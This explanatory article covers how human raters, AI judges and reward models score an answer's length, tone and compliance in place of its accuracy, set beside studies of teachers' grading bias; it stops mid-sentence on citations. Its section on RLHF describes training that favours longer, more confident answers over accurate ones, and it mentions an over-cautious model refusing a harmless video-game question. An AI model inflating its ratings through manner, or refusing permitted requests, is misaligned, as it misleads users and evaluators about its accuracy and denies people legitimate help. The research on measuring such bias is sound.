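# When graders of AI outputs score conduct in place of accuracy: how ratings depart from capability, and what corrects them

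## What is the difference between scoring conduct and scoring accuracy?

People and AI models grade the outputs of AI systems to rank those systems, choose between candidate answers and train new models. A grade can reflect accuracy, which is whether the answer is right, or conduct, which covers the answer's length, layout and tone, and whether it does what the user asked. Many graders combine the two in a single score, which can misrepresent what the system is able to do.

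*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an automatic scorer of the type that developers use in training. The scorer rated several answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct one said in a single sentence that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, with a cat in a sealed box both alive and dead until someone observes it. It scored 4.48. A wrong answer, which replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" and added a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. A grader who looks up the term will pass the short answer and fail the long one. Without checking, the grader sees two fluent answers and has no reason to mark down the fuller one.

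Liu and colleagues also tested the wrong sentence without its closing clause, and it scored 4.47. The factual error therefore lowered the score by only 0.01, while the extra clause raised it by 0.19. They chose this prompt as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Graders and formats

This field uses three kinds of grader. A person reads an answer and rates it. An AI judge is a language model that receives the question, the answer and written instructions, and returns a verdict (papers call this "LLM-as-a-judge"). A reward model, like the scorer in the cat example, takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns one number, *R*(*x*, *y*).

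Developers usually fit a reward model to pairs of responses in which a person or an AI judge has already picked a winner. The fitting procedure adjusts *R* to make this quantity small, on average over the pairs:

−log σ( *R*(*x*, winner) − *R*(*x*, loser) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula contains no term for truth. If the winners in the data tend to be longer, a reward model that favours length will fit the data better than one that does not.

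Graders either score one answer on a fixed scale, say 1 to 7 (absolute rating), or pick the better of two answers, sometimes with the option of a tie (pairwise preference). Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, describe weaknesses in both formats. Absolute ratings lack a point of comparison, and graders use the same scale differently. Comparing answers exaggerates small differences, including unimportant ones of tone. In one test they used pairs of answers that differed in manner but followed the same formatting instructions equally well. Four AI judges (Llama and Qwen models that newer ones have since overtaken) gave both answers the same absolute score in 85 to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% when comparing them side by side.

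### What counts as conduct and what counts as accuracy

Conduct has three parts: style, demeanour and compliance. Style covers length and formatting. Demeanour covers confidence, warmth and politeness. An answer can state the same facts assertively or hesitantly, with or without flattery. Compliance is whether the system obeys the request or refuses it. *RM-Bench* includes the question "How to kill an enemy in Video Game?", which an over-cautious model declines to answer. *RM-Bench* treats that refusal as the worse response, but treats a refusal as the better response when a user asks how to make a bomb. A bare refusal makes no factual claim to check, so a grader who scores it is scoring only conduct.

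Scoring accuracy requires a check from outside the answer, which can be a known solution, a test or an expert. Liu and colleagues checked computer code with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code produces the required output. They compared final answers in mathematics with known ones, and had human annotators verify the claims in factual chat. A model's measured capability is its performance over many tasks with checks like these.

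Some outputs cannot be checked this way. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "subjectivity" only for judgments with no single correct answer, such as whether a response is interesting or suitably cautious. Whether a condolence letter is warm enough is a similar judgment, so a grader who considers warmth there is not neglecting accuracy.

Graders can also be told explicitly to score conduct. The prompt used in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tells the AI judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. A judge that gives a thorough answer a high mark is following those instructions, and there is a serious case for including thoroughness in the score. But readers who treat the score as a measure of correctness will misread it. The same prompt tells the judge not to let length affect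 the verdict, which is hard to reconcile with considering "level of detail", since adding detail makes an answer longer.

The more troublesome situation is a leak, in which the instructions name one criterion and conduct affects the score anyway. Tripathi and colleagues define it formally. Let *y* be a response to prompt *x*, let *p* be the criterion, and let *y_f* be a rewrite that adds some feature *f*, such as an assertive tone, while meeting *p* exactly as well as before. The evaluation has leaked if

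*R*(*y* | *x*, *p*) ≠ *R*(*y_f* | *x*, *p*)

where *R* now stands for the verdict of any grader. Tripathi and colleagues told their AI judges to assess only whether responses obeyed formatting instructions, and a program confirmed that they did. The pairwise verdicts still leaned towards assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites.

They then rewrote the losing answer of each pair in MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, in one of these three manners. The judges reversed their preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons and in about 9% of cases under absolute rating. The formatting test is clearer evidence that manner affects ratings, because no program can check MT-Bench answers and some rewrites may have changed the substance as well as the manner.

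### A two-term model of a rating

The simplest way to write down a mixed score is as a weighted sum:

rating = *a* × accuracy + *b* × conduct + noise

The weights *a* and *b* belong to the grader, and noise is random variation that averages to zero. Suppose that, on scales from 0 to 100, model A has accuracy 80 and conduct 50, while model B has accuracy 70 and conduct 80. If the grader gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and conduct a weight of 0.4, then, ignoring noise, model A gets 48 + 20 = 68 and model B gets 42 + 32 = 74, so the less accurate model ranks first.

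| Weight on accuracy | Weight on conduct | Model A | Model B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 80 | 70 | A |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 72.5 | 72.5 | tie |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 68 | 74 | B |

Model B outranks model A when *b* times its lead in conduct exceeds *a* times its deficit in accuracy. Its lead is 30 points and its deficit is 10, so any weight on conduct above a quarter puts B first. The ranking can therefore be wrong even if every rating gives accuracy more weight than conduct. Collecting more ratings does not help, because averaging reduces the noise but not the conduct term.

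Weighted sums describe real AI judges fairly well. Cao and colleagues had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on each of 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. They fitted one weight per attribute to each judge's overall choices, and the weighted sums predicted about 82% of those choices. Each judge's weights were nearly the same on separate halves of the data, but they differed considerably between judges. Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open models, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while its successor, Gemma-4-31B, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. These weights summarise a judge's behaviour and need not match anything the model computes internally. Many of the pairs contain no wrong answer, so a large weight on empathy doesn't prove a fault.

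When conduct affects ratings, the ranking of models by accuracy stays correct in two cases. The first is when conduct is equal across the models, because it then adds the same amount to every rating. Style control, a statistical correction used on some leaderboards, tries to create this condition after the ratings are collected. The second is when more accurate models also score higher on conduct, which widens the gaps between ratings but doesn't change the order.

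*RM-Bench* builds these cases into its design. It has each right and each wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting, which gives nine pairings for every prompt. In the "easy" pairings, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, the right answer has the richer style, so a bias towards length and formatting favours it. In the "hard" pairings, the wrong answer has the richer style. A reward model that responds only to content does well on both. One of the leading reward models of 2024 picked the right answer in 46.6% of the hard pairings, below the 50% expected by chance. Testing it only on easy pairings would not have revealed this problem.

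### Severity and halo

Researchers who study human examiners use two more terms for rating errors, severity and halo. Severity is a grader's constant tendency to score lower or higher than a reference standard. Halo occurs when one impression affects scores on unrelated criteria. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 in ratings of people, where a general feeling that someone was good or bad influenced the marks for each quality.

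*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compares the scores of 12 AI judges with human scores on 977 practice essays by Brazilian students, graded from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 below. Yet every judge's scores correlated with the human scores to about the same degree, between .47 and .56. Raising or lowering all of a judge's scores by the same amount does not change the correlation, so correlation cannot detect severity.

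The constant doesn't affect a ranking either. If a severe grader takes 20 points off everything, models A and B fall from 68 and 74 to 48 and 54, and their order does not change. This holds only if the same grader scores every model. If a severe grader marks one model and a lenient grader marks another, the difference in severity can change the order. Severity also matters when there is a pass mark. With the pass mark at 600 points, 56% of all the essays had a passing human score but a failing score from one of the harsher judges.

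In practice, severity also doesn't always fit the definition, because it can vary with the quality of the essay. Sunkavalli found that on two of four sets of English essays, the judges marked strong essays down more than weak ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Adjusting all of a judge's scores by the same amount will therefore not always correct them.

Halo can reorder a ranking because the bonus differs from answer to answer. In the two-term model it works through the grader's impression of accuracy. Suppose that a grader who cannot check the facts lets a good manner raise that impression:

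perceived accuracy = accuracy + *h* × conduct

Putting this in place of accuracy gives

rating = *a* × accuracy + (*b* + *a* × *h*) × conduct + noise

Instructions to score correctness alone may bring *b* down to zero, but they don't change *h*, so conduct keeps a weight of *a* × *h* in the score. Even when *b* is zero, model B scores higher than model A once *h* exceeds one third. The same mechanism penalises a curt answer, because its plainness lowers the grader's opinion of its facts.

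Some evidence suggests that judgments of accuracy are less reliable than judgments of other attributes. When two judges in the study by Cao and colleagues picked different winners, they still agreed on which response had more of a given attribute in 85.9% of comparisons on average, but they agreed on factual accuracy in only 64.2%. This disagreement leaves room for a halo effect, in which a judge's impression of other qualities influences the accuracy rating, but doesn't demonstrate one. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews studies in which AI judges confused distinct criteria, such as fluency and relevance.

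One remedy for halo is to ask the judge about each criterion separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method, citing the old research on halo in human raters. Sunkavalli tried it on six cheaper judges, measuring halo as the correlation that remains between sub-scores after accounting for the real quality of the essays. Scoring each of the five essay criteria in a separate request cut the median halo from .31 to .16. His two comparisons of AI judges with trained people pointed in opposite directions, so whether AI judges show more halo is an open question.

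### Three forms of drift

Drift is a departure of ratings from measured capability, and it takes three forms.

Drift between models, as with A and B, occurs when one model's rating overstates its accuracy more than another's does at the same time. A table of each model's rating and checked results will show this drift.

Scores can drift over time because the grader changed, even if the work stayed the same. Sunkavalli had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 score the same essays, and the newer version gave 133 points less on average. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability would have recorded a sharp decline in writing that never happened. A leaderboard that pools verdicts from two versions of a grader runs a similar risk.

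Training can make ratings drift from capability when developers use the ratings as a target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce outputs that get high ratings from people or from a reward model fitted to human ratings. If the rating gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and conduct a weight of 0.4, training will favour conduct whenever a point of conduct takes less than two thirds of the effort of a point of accuracy. Making answers longer and more confident often takes less effort than making them more accurate. Ratings then rise while measured capability stays the same, so they become misleading even for a model whose conduct used to match its accuracy.

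The labels that graders learn from can bias them in the same direction. Feng and colleagues examined JudgeLM-100K, a collection of scored answers for training AI judges. One question asks whether eating too many eggs can cause diarrhoea. The answer "no" has a score of 2 out of 10. A rival answer has a score of 4, although it also says no and first covers unrelated questions about barking dogs, sunburn and pillowcases. Feng and colleagues interpret the higher score as a reward for length alone. The longer answer does add a sentence of explanation, which might justify a higher score, but hardly double. The bias is not uniform, since another label in the collection favours the shorter of two answers. An AI judge that learns from such labels can pass their faults on to every model that trains on its scores.

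## Do human examiners mark behaviour in place of knowledge?

Schools offer the cleanest evidence because a pupil can receive two marks for the same knowledge, one from a teacher who knows how the pupil behaves in class and one from a blind marker who does not. If well-behaved pupils do better with the teacher than with the blind marker, their behaviour may have raised the teacher's marks. Hiding the pupil's name works here because the behaviour took place outside the exam script, but hiding an AI's name would not hide its manner, which is part of the answer's text.

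### What two marks can reveal

Andersland (2017), in *The Extent of Bias in Grading*, sets out when a gap between the two marks shows bias. In simplified form:

blind mark = ability + luck on the day + marker's error

teacher's mark = ability + luck on the day + marker's error + bias

If both people mark the same script, ability and luck cancel out when we subtract one mark from the other. Only the bias and the markers' errors remain, and the errors average out over many scripts. If the pupil sits two different exams, more is left over:

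teacher's mark − blind mark = bias + difference in skills tested + effect of exam format + noise

A pupil who panics in national exams will get a higher mark in class, even from a fair teacher. *The Long-Term Effects of Teachers' Gender Stereotypes* (2022) lists other innocent causes of a gap between class and exam marks, such as lessons that favour content one group is better at.

The average gap between markers is a poor guide to bias even when they mark the same script, because markers differ in severity. Andersland compared the marks that pupils' own teachers and anonymous colleagues gave the same 99 scripts from two schools in Bergen, Norway. The teachers' marks were higher by 0.17 standard deviations (SD, the usual measure of how widely marks spread). The gap between teachers' course grades and marks on a separate national exam, which outsiders marked, was 0.42 SD. In another region,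 where outsiders marked the same scripts as the teachers, the same-script gap was the larger of the two. Outsiders seem to be stricter whatever they mark. Evidence of bias therefore has to come from comparing groups of pupils, since a strict marker lowers the marks of both groups.

In Andersland's data, teachers were more generous to weak pupils than to strong ones, perhaps because they avoid failing a pupil they know. This can look like favouritism towards a group whose pupils are weaker on average. Immigrant pupils in Bergen appeared to get a bonus from their teachers, but it almost disappeared once he compared pupils of equal ability. *Discrimination in Grading?* (Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme, 2026) finds that minority pupils in Germany trail by less in teachers' ratings than in anonymous tests, which may have the same explanation.

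### Teacher-marked and computer-marked exams in Brazil

*Discriminating Behavior* (Ferman and Fontes, 2021) applied this comparison to classroom behaviour. It used 2019 records on about 23,000 pupils at 80 private schools in Brazil, all run by one company. Six times a year, the pupils took two exams on the same material. One was a multiple-choice exam covering several subjects, marked by computer. The other covered a single subject and usually included written answers, which the teacher marked.

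The two exams were otherwise much alike. The same central team wrote both, pupils sat both in their own classroom while inspectors watched, and both counted towards the final grade. Under the school rules, teachers had to mark the exam on knowledge alone, but they could take behaviour into account in a separate subjective grade worth 10% of the total.

Teachers also logged behaviour on an online platform. They could report good behaviour (dedication, participation or good interaction with classmates) or bad behaviour (excessive talking, phone use, lack of interest or unfinished tasks). The average pupil received 44 good reports and 12 bad ones over the year. Ferman and Fontes called pupils well behaved if they were in the top quarter for good reports relative to their classmates, and badly behaved if they were in the top quarter for bad ones. They counted only reports made before the exam.

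Their equation, leaving out some controls, was

teacher's mark = δ × blind mark + β × behaviour + noise

Here β is the difference that behaviour makes between pupils with the same blind mark. Ferman and Fontes compared pupils only with others in the same classroom, so a strict teacher could not distort the result.

In teacher-marked mathematics exams, well-behaved pupils scored 0.65 SD above the others, and badly behaved pupils scored 0.42 SD below. Most of these gaps reflected knowledge, because they also appeared in the computer's blind marks. After accounting for the blind mark, gender, ethnicity, age and results in other subjects, Ferman and Fontes found a bonus of 0.11 SD for good behaviour and a penalty of 0.14 SD for bad behaviour. If marks follow a bell curve, the penalty would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 44th percentile.

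Their article in the *Journal of Public Economics*, *Assessing knowledge or classroom behavior?* (Ferman and Fontes, 2022), reaches the same conclusion with somewhat different figures. *Grading bias, classroom behaviour, and assessing student knowledge* (2023), a post on an economics blog, quotes them.

| Effect on teacher-marked mathematics (SD) | Working paper, 2021 | Published article, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
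| Good behaviour, before accounting for knowledge | +0.65 | +0.54 |
| Bad behaviour, before accounting for knowledge | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| Good behaviour, after accounting for knowledge | +0.11 | +0.14 |
| Bad behaviour, after accounting for knowledge | −0.14 | −0.14 |

The published version uses behaviour reports from every teacher except the one who marked the exam, which may explain some of the change. Ferman and Fontes also claim in its abstract that behaviour accounts for a large part of the discrimination against boys in grading. In the working paper, the penalty for being a boy fell by about a third, from 0.08 to 0.05 SD, once they took behaviour into account.

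### Checks on the Brazilian result

A blind mark is a noisy measure of knowledge, and the noise can make a fair teacher look biased. Suppose two pupils get 70 on the blind exam, but only one of them behaves well. If well-behaved pupils are generally better at mathematics, the well-behaved one probably scored below their usual level and the other above it. The well-behaved pupil will tend to do better on the next exam, even if the teacher is fair.

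Measurement error in test scores can account for a large part of what looks like teacher bias. In *Teacher bias or measurement error?*, Van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen (2024) studied 148,019 Dutch pupils whose teachers recommended them for different types of secondary school. Children from poorer families got lower recommendations than richer children with the same test scores, but measurement error explained 35 to 43% of that gap.

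Ferman and Fontes dealt with the noise by using each pupil's previous blind score as an instrument. Luck on one exam barely predicts luck on the next, so the part of the current score that the previous one predicts should mostly reflect lasting knowledge. They used only that part to measure knowledge. In the version with the fewest controls, this reduced the bonus from 0.44 to 0.12 SD and the penalty from 0.32 to 0.16 SD, which suggests that much of the apparent bias was noise.

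The instrument has a weakness because, as Andersland points out, teachers know their pupils' earlier results, and these may influence their marking directly. Ferman and Fontes show that if they do, under some further assumptions, their method understates the effect of behaviour and an ordinary regression overstates it, so the true value should lie between the two estimates. The range is narrow for the penalty, at 0.14 to 0.17 SD, but wider for the bonus, at 0.11 to 0.23 SD, so the size of the bonus is less certain.

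Van Huizen and colleagues object that the correction assumes purely random errors in the test scores. Ferman and Fontes also subtracted the blind mark from the teacher's mark, which avoids the correction, and got similar results (0.13 and 0.15). That method assumes that a point on one exam is worth a point on the other, which their main estimate of δ, 1.01, supports.

They next tested whether the two exams measured different skills. In most of the schools, a computer marked the third and sixth single-subject exams of the year. If the gap came from the type of exam, behaviour should have predicted those results too. But after accounting for knowledge, good behaviour had an effect of 0.03 SD and bad behaviour −0.01, neither significantly different from zero. The effect appeared only when a teacher did the marking. This is the most convincing of the checks, but it is incomplete because the computer-marked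 exams had no written answers.

Teachers might therefore have been rewarding neat handwriting or clear writing, which well-behaved pupils may be better at. To test this, Ferman and Fontes used essays that an outside team had marked blind. Accounting for the essay scores barely changed the results in mathematics. To keep the exam format the same, they also compared teacher-marked essays with blind-marked ones, and found a bonus of 0.21 SD and a penalty of 0.17 SD.

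The behaviour logs could also be biased, because a mathematics teacher who dislikes a pupil may both report bad behaviour and mark the exam harshly. Ferman and Fontes therefore repeated the analysis with reports from teachers of other subjects, and then with reports from the previous year, by teachers who no longer taught the pupil. The estimates changed by no more than 0.04 SD.

Even so, the reports may not be objective. Keller (2025), in *Biased Behavior Assessments and the Gender Gap in School Grades*, argues that teachers may judge the same misbehaviour more kindly in a girl than in a boy. Ferman and Fontes accept that several teachers could be reacting to a trait missing from the study's data. Strictly speaking, they therefore measured the effect of a pupil's reputation for good or bad behaviour.

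### The effect on who passes

At these schools a final grade of 60 was enough to move up a year. Pupils with lower grades had to take another exam on the whole year's work, but at most schools the teachers could meet and excuse anyone with a grade between 40 and 60. There was no official rule for deciding whom to excuse.

Ferman and Fontes compared pupils with the same final grade. Among those with grades between 53 and 58, badly behaved pupils were almost 10 percentage points more likely than others to have to take the extra exam, and well-behaved pupils were less likely by a similar amount. Over the whole range from 41 to 59, the difference was about 5 percentage points in each direction. They found no such effect for gender, ethnicity or being old for the year. Behaviour affected these decisions twice, because the final grade already included the teachers' biased exam marks.

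They then simulated how many pupils would have to repeat the year. If teachers had marked every exam with the bias found in mathematics, 6.4% of badly behaved pupils would have repeated the year, compared with 3.6% if behaviour had not influenced marks or pass decisions. Removing this influence would have raised the figure for well-behaved pupils from 0.17% to 0.48%. The simulation assumes that pupils would have behaved and studied the same way under either system.

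### Randomised experiments on the halo effect

The Brazilian pupils' behaviour was not randomly assigned, so some unmeasured difference between them could still matter. Malouff, Emmerton and Schutte (2013), in *The Risk of a Halo Bias as a Reason to Keep Students Anonymous During Grading*, avoided this problem by having all the graders mark the same student. They randomly assigned psychology lecturers and teaching assistants to mark either a good or a poor oral presentation by her. All the graders then marked the same piece of her writing on an unrelated topic. Those who had seen the good presentation gave the writing 4.2 points more on average.

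In *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students*, Malouff, Stein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 159 graders from more than 60 disciplines and added a group who saw no presentation. In the video of the poor presentation, the student wore casual clothes, repeated herself and gave unsophisticated advice. In the good one, she was smartly dressed, made eye contact and gave detailed advice. The written work was a short email with several spelling mistakes. The researchers told graders to assume that its content was fine and to mark only the quality of the writing, from 0 to 100.

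The group who saw the good presentation gave the email 3.4 more points on average than the group who saw the poor one (*d* = 0.36, where *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the SD of the marks). The average for the group who saw no presentation fell in between and did not differ significantly from either, so it is unclear whether the good presentation raised marks, the poor one lowered them, or both.

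The statistical evidence from this experiment is weak. The 3.4-point gap comes from data in which the researchers had moved three extreme marks closer to the rest. Without that adjustment, the effect was 0.31 and not significant, even on the more lenient one-tailed test. A test for a steady rise across the three groups was barely significant with or without the adjustment (*p* = 0.049 without it). The two videos also differed in both appearance and competence, so the experiment can't show which of them influenced the graders.

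*Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) gives firmer support by pooling 20 experiments with 1,935 graders. In each experiment, the graders learned something irrelevant about the student, such as ethnicity, unattractiveness or poor earlier work. The average effect was *g* = 0.36 (*g* is similar to *d*), and no type of information had a significantly larger effect than the others. The average therefore describes irrelevant information in general, and the effect of classroom behaviour could be larger or smaller.

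The halo effect in these experiments can't be read as three times the Brazilian bonus of 0.11, because the two numbers are in different units. In the 2014 experiment everyone marked the same email, so the SD of between 9 and 10 points describes how much graders disagreed about one piece of work. The Brazilian SD describes how much pupils' results differed from one another.

### Behaviour as evidence of ability

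A teacher might use behaviour as a clue to what a pupil knows. Economists call this statistical discrimination. When an answer is ambiguous, the teacher combines it with an expectation:

estimate of knowledge = *w* × evidence in the script + (1 − *w*) × expectation for pupils who behave this way

The weight *w* is larger when the script is clearer. A teacher who marks this way isn't trying to reward anyone, and the expectation may be correct on average, but a badly behaved pupil who has learned the material will still lose marks.

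The Malouff experiments can't rule out statistical discrimination, in which graders use what they have seen of a student to estimate the quality of the work, because a grader who has seen a competent presentation might reasonably expect competent writing. Ferman and Fontes tested three predictions of this explanation. Behaviour should matter less in classes where badly behaved pupils know as much as the rest, but its effect was larger there. It should matter less as teachers see more of a pupil's work, but the bonus for good behaviour stayed constant over the year, and the penalty for bad behaviour was smallest on the earliest exam they could test. It should also matter less in subjects that leave less room for judgement, but its effect was similar across subjects. They conclude that statistical discrimination is an unlikely explanation.

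The third test is less convincing than the other two. The bonus for good behaviour was larger in essays (0.21 SD) than in mathematics (about 0.1 SD), as statistical discrimination predicts, but the two estimates use different samples and controls. When Ferman and Fontes entered all seven types of behaviour together, participation earned the largest bonus and lack of interest the largest penalty, while phone use had little effect. This also leaves some doubt, because participation and interest are plausible signs of learning. Ferman and Fontes acknowledge that their tests would not detect teachers who hold fixed beliefs about badly behaved pupils or revise those beliefs slowly.

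### Behaviour as something to reward

Teachers might also raise marks on purpose, to encourage good behaviour. Ferman and Fontes grant that this could benefit both the pupil and the class, but they point out that the schools' rules forbid it and that teachers could already reward behaviour through the subjective grade. Teachers gave nearly everyone a similar subjective grade, and behaviour affected the exam marks instead. The data don't show whether teachers consciously adjusted those marks. Deliberate reward is a less likely explanation in the Malouff experiments, because the graders had no class to manage.

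*Grading bias, classroom behaviour, and assessing student knowledge* defends some mixing of behaviour and knowledge on the different ground that employers and universities want grades that predict future performance. It cites Swedish research in which school grades predicted university graduation about twice as strongly as a standardised test did, possibly because grades also capture effort and motivation. This is a reason to include behaviour in an overall grade, but a weaker reason to include it in a mathematics exam mark, which pupils and parents rely on to learn how much mathematics the pupil knows.

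## Do people rating AI answers mistake manner for correctness?

A rater can see at a glance whether an AI answer refuses the request, sounds confident or has tidy headings, but finding out whether it is true takes close reading and often a search. Raters paid per answer therefore have a reason to skip the search and judge by those visible features.

Even raters who look for errors miss many of them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined summaries in which people had already marked the factual errors, and found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that the original annotators had passed as consistent with their source. Raters also raise false alarms. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rechecked 108 error marks that crowdworkers had made in machine-written texts and judged only 45.3% correct, although the workers had passed a qualifying test.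 When raters are this unsure of the facts, an answer's manner can influence them.

### What overall scores respond to

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment on this question in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four AI models wrote most of these texts, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. Crowdworkers answered ten yes-or-no questions about each text: whether it was harmful, ungrammatical, beyond what a chatbot can do, repetitive, badly formatted, irrelevant, factually wrong, inconsistent with the request or self-contradictory, and whether it refused a reasonable request. Other crowdworkers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

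Hosking and colleagues then estimated how far each error lowered the overall score:

overall score = constant − (*w*₁ × error₁ + … + *w*₁₀ × error₁₀) + noise

Each *w* is the number of points the score loses when raters report that error. Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered the score by much less. The method, Lasso regression, sets weak weights to zero. It did this for four types of error, probably because they were very rare.

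Part of this is reasonable, since a refusal gives the user nothing, while an answer with one wrong fact may still help. The weights also depend on the errors that raters reported, which differ from the errors present. Agreement among the crowdworkers was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Noisy labels shrink a regression weight, so raters may care more about the factual errors they notice than the weight suggests. Even so, errors that no rater notices do not lower the scores.

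### A test for halo using mismatched answers

Hosking and colleagues also gave raters some answers that belonged to a different request. Suppose a correct recipe for sloe gin appears under a request to summarise a news article. The recipe is irrelevant there, but the mismatch doesn't make it less accurate or more self-contradictory. A rater who judges each criterion separately should therefore lower its score for relevance but not for factual accuracy or self-contradiction.

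The raters noticed the mismatch and scored the misplaced answer below the other answer in over 97% of pairs. They correctly left its marks for repetition, refusal and formatting unchanged, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it. Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect from the raters' first impression of the whole answer.

The factual errors that raters marked could have an innocent explanation. A rater might call a product description false because it describes the wrong product, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. This explanation is less plausible for self-contradiction, which a rater can judge from the answer's text alone.

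### Assertive and cautious answers

The second experiment tested manner directly. Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to write either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Another pair of instructions asked for complex or simple language. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 of the answers without seeing the instructions. Because a change of tone might also change the number of real errors, the three researchers checked 300 answers themselves as a reference standard.

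The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so they left refusals out of the main comparison. These are the shares of the remaining answers with a factual error:

| Hidden instruction | Reported by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones, while the crowdworkers reported errors in fewer than a third as many. The crowdworkers' reports therefore made the assertive answers look the most accurate, when they were the least. Even if all their reports were right, the crowdworkers caught only 9% of the faulty assertive answers (2.2 divided by 24.6), compared with 57% of the faulty cautious ones. These shares are rough, because the researchers checked only some of the answers.

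Inconsistency with the request followed the same pattern. Complex language did not mislead the crowdworkers in the way that sounding sure of the facts did. They reported factual errors in 4.4% of the complex answers and 5.1% of the simple ones, and the researchers also found errors in fewer of the complex answers (18.6% against 25.0%).

The experiment has several weaknesses. If the 300 checked answers were spread evenly over the five versions, each of the researchers' percentages is based on 60 answers or fewer. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and they call their labels a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate. The models date from 2023, and newer models' errors may be rarer and harder to spot.

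Tone and content also changed together, as cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The researchers' count accounts for differences in the number of errors but not in how easy they are to spot, and an error may be easier to spot in a short answer. Across all the answers, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, but this could mean either that raters rewarded assertiveness or that they thought good answers sounded more assertive.

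### Errors planted in otherwise similar answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in the answers themselves, so they didn't need a reference standard. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then corrected by hand any that didn't follow the instructions. Some versions were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some contained language mistakes. Each came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress.

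Crowdworkers compared the versions in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one version's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of the wins, with a tie as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Expert annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1,025 | 892 |
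| Correct, short | 970 | 1,029 |
| Several major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 |

At equal length, the crowdworkers preferred the correct answer by only 66 points, an expected win rate of 59%. They rated an answer with several major errors above the short correct one when it was 50 words longer. The experts put the short correct answer 137 points ahead, an expected win rate of 69%.

The raters had to pick the better answer, and a longer answer to a general question can be more useful. Wu and Aji therefore also had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, the crowdworkers still gave nearly the same rating to short correct answers (963) and short answers with major errors (955). Usefulness can't explain that result, so the crowdworkers either did not notice the errors or did not check for them.

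### Longer explanations and users' confidence

Length also affects how much people believe an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a multiple-choice exam question or a trivia question with an AI model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In the main experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths, each worded as unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a statement of confidence.

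In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. Longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

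The wording also affected people's confidence, which was much higher for "I am sure" than for "I am somewhat sure" and lowest for "I am not sure". Trusting a confident tone is a mistake only when the tone is unrelated to accuracy. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for people reading the models' ordinary explanations. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements became more accurate. Raters who respond to confidence are therefore using a signal that could be informative but is unreliable in ordinary explanations.

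The study used older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). Most participants could not have answered the exam questions unaided, so the findings apply more to people who cannot check an answer than to people who can but don't bother.

### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation invites the reader to check a claim, but it also makes an unchecked claim look better supported. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from members of the public who put their own questions to two anonymous AI systems with web search and chose the better answer. They analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise preferences into a strength score *s* for each system, and added a term for the difference in some feature, such as the number of citations:

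P(A beats B) = σ( *s*_A − *s*_B + β × difference in feature )

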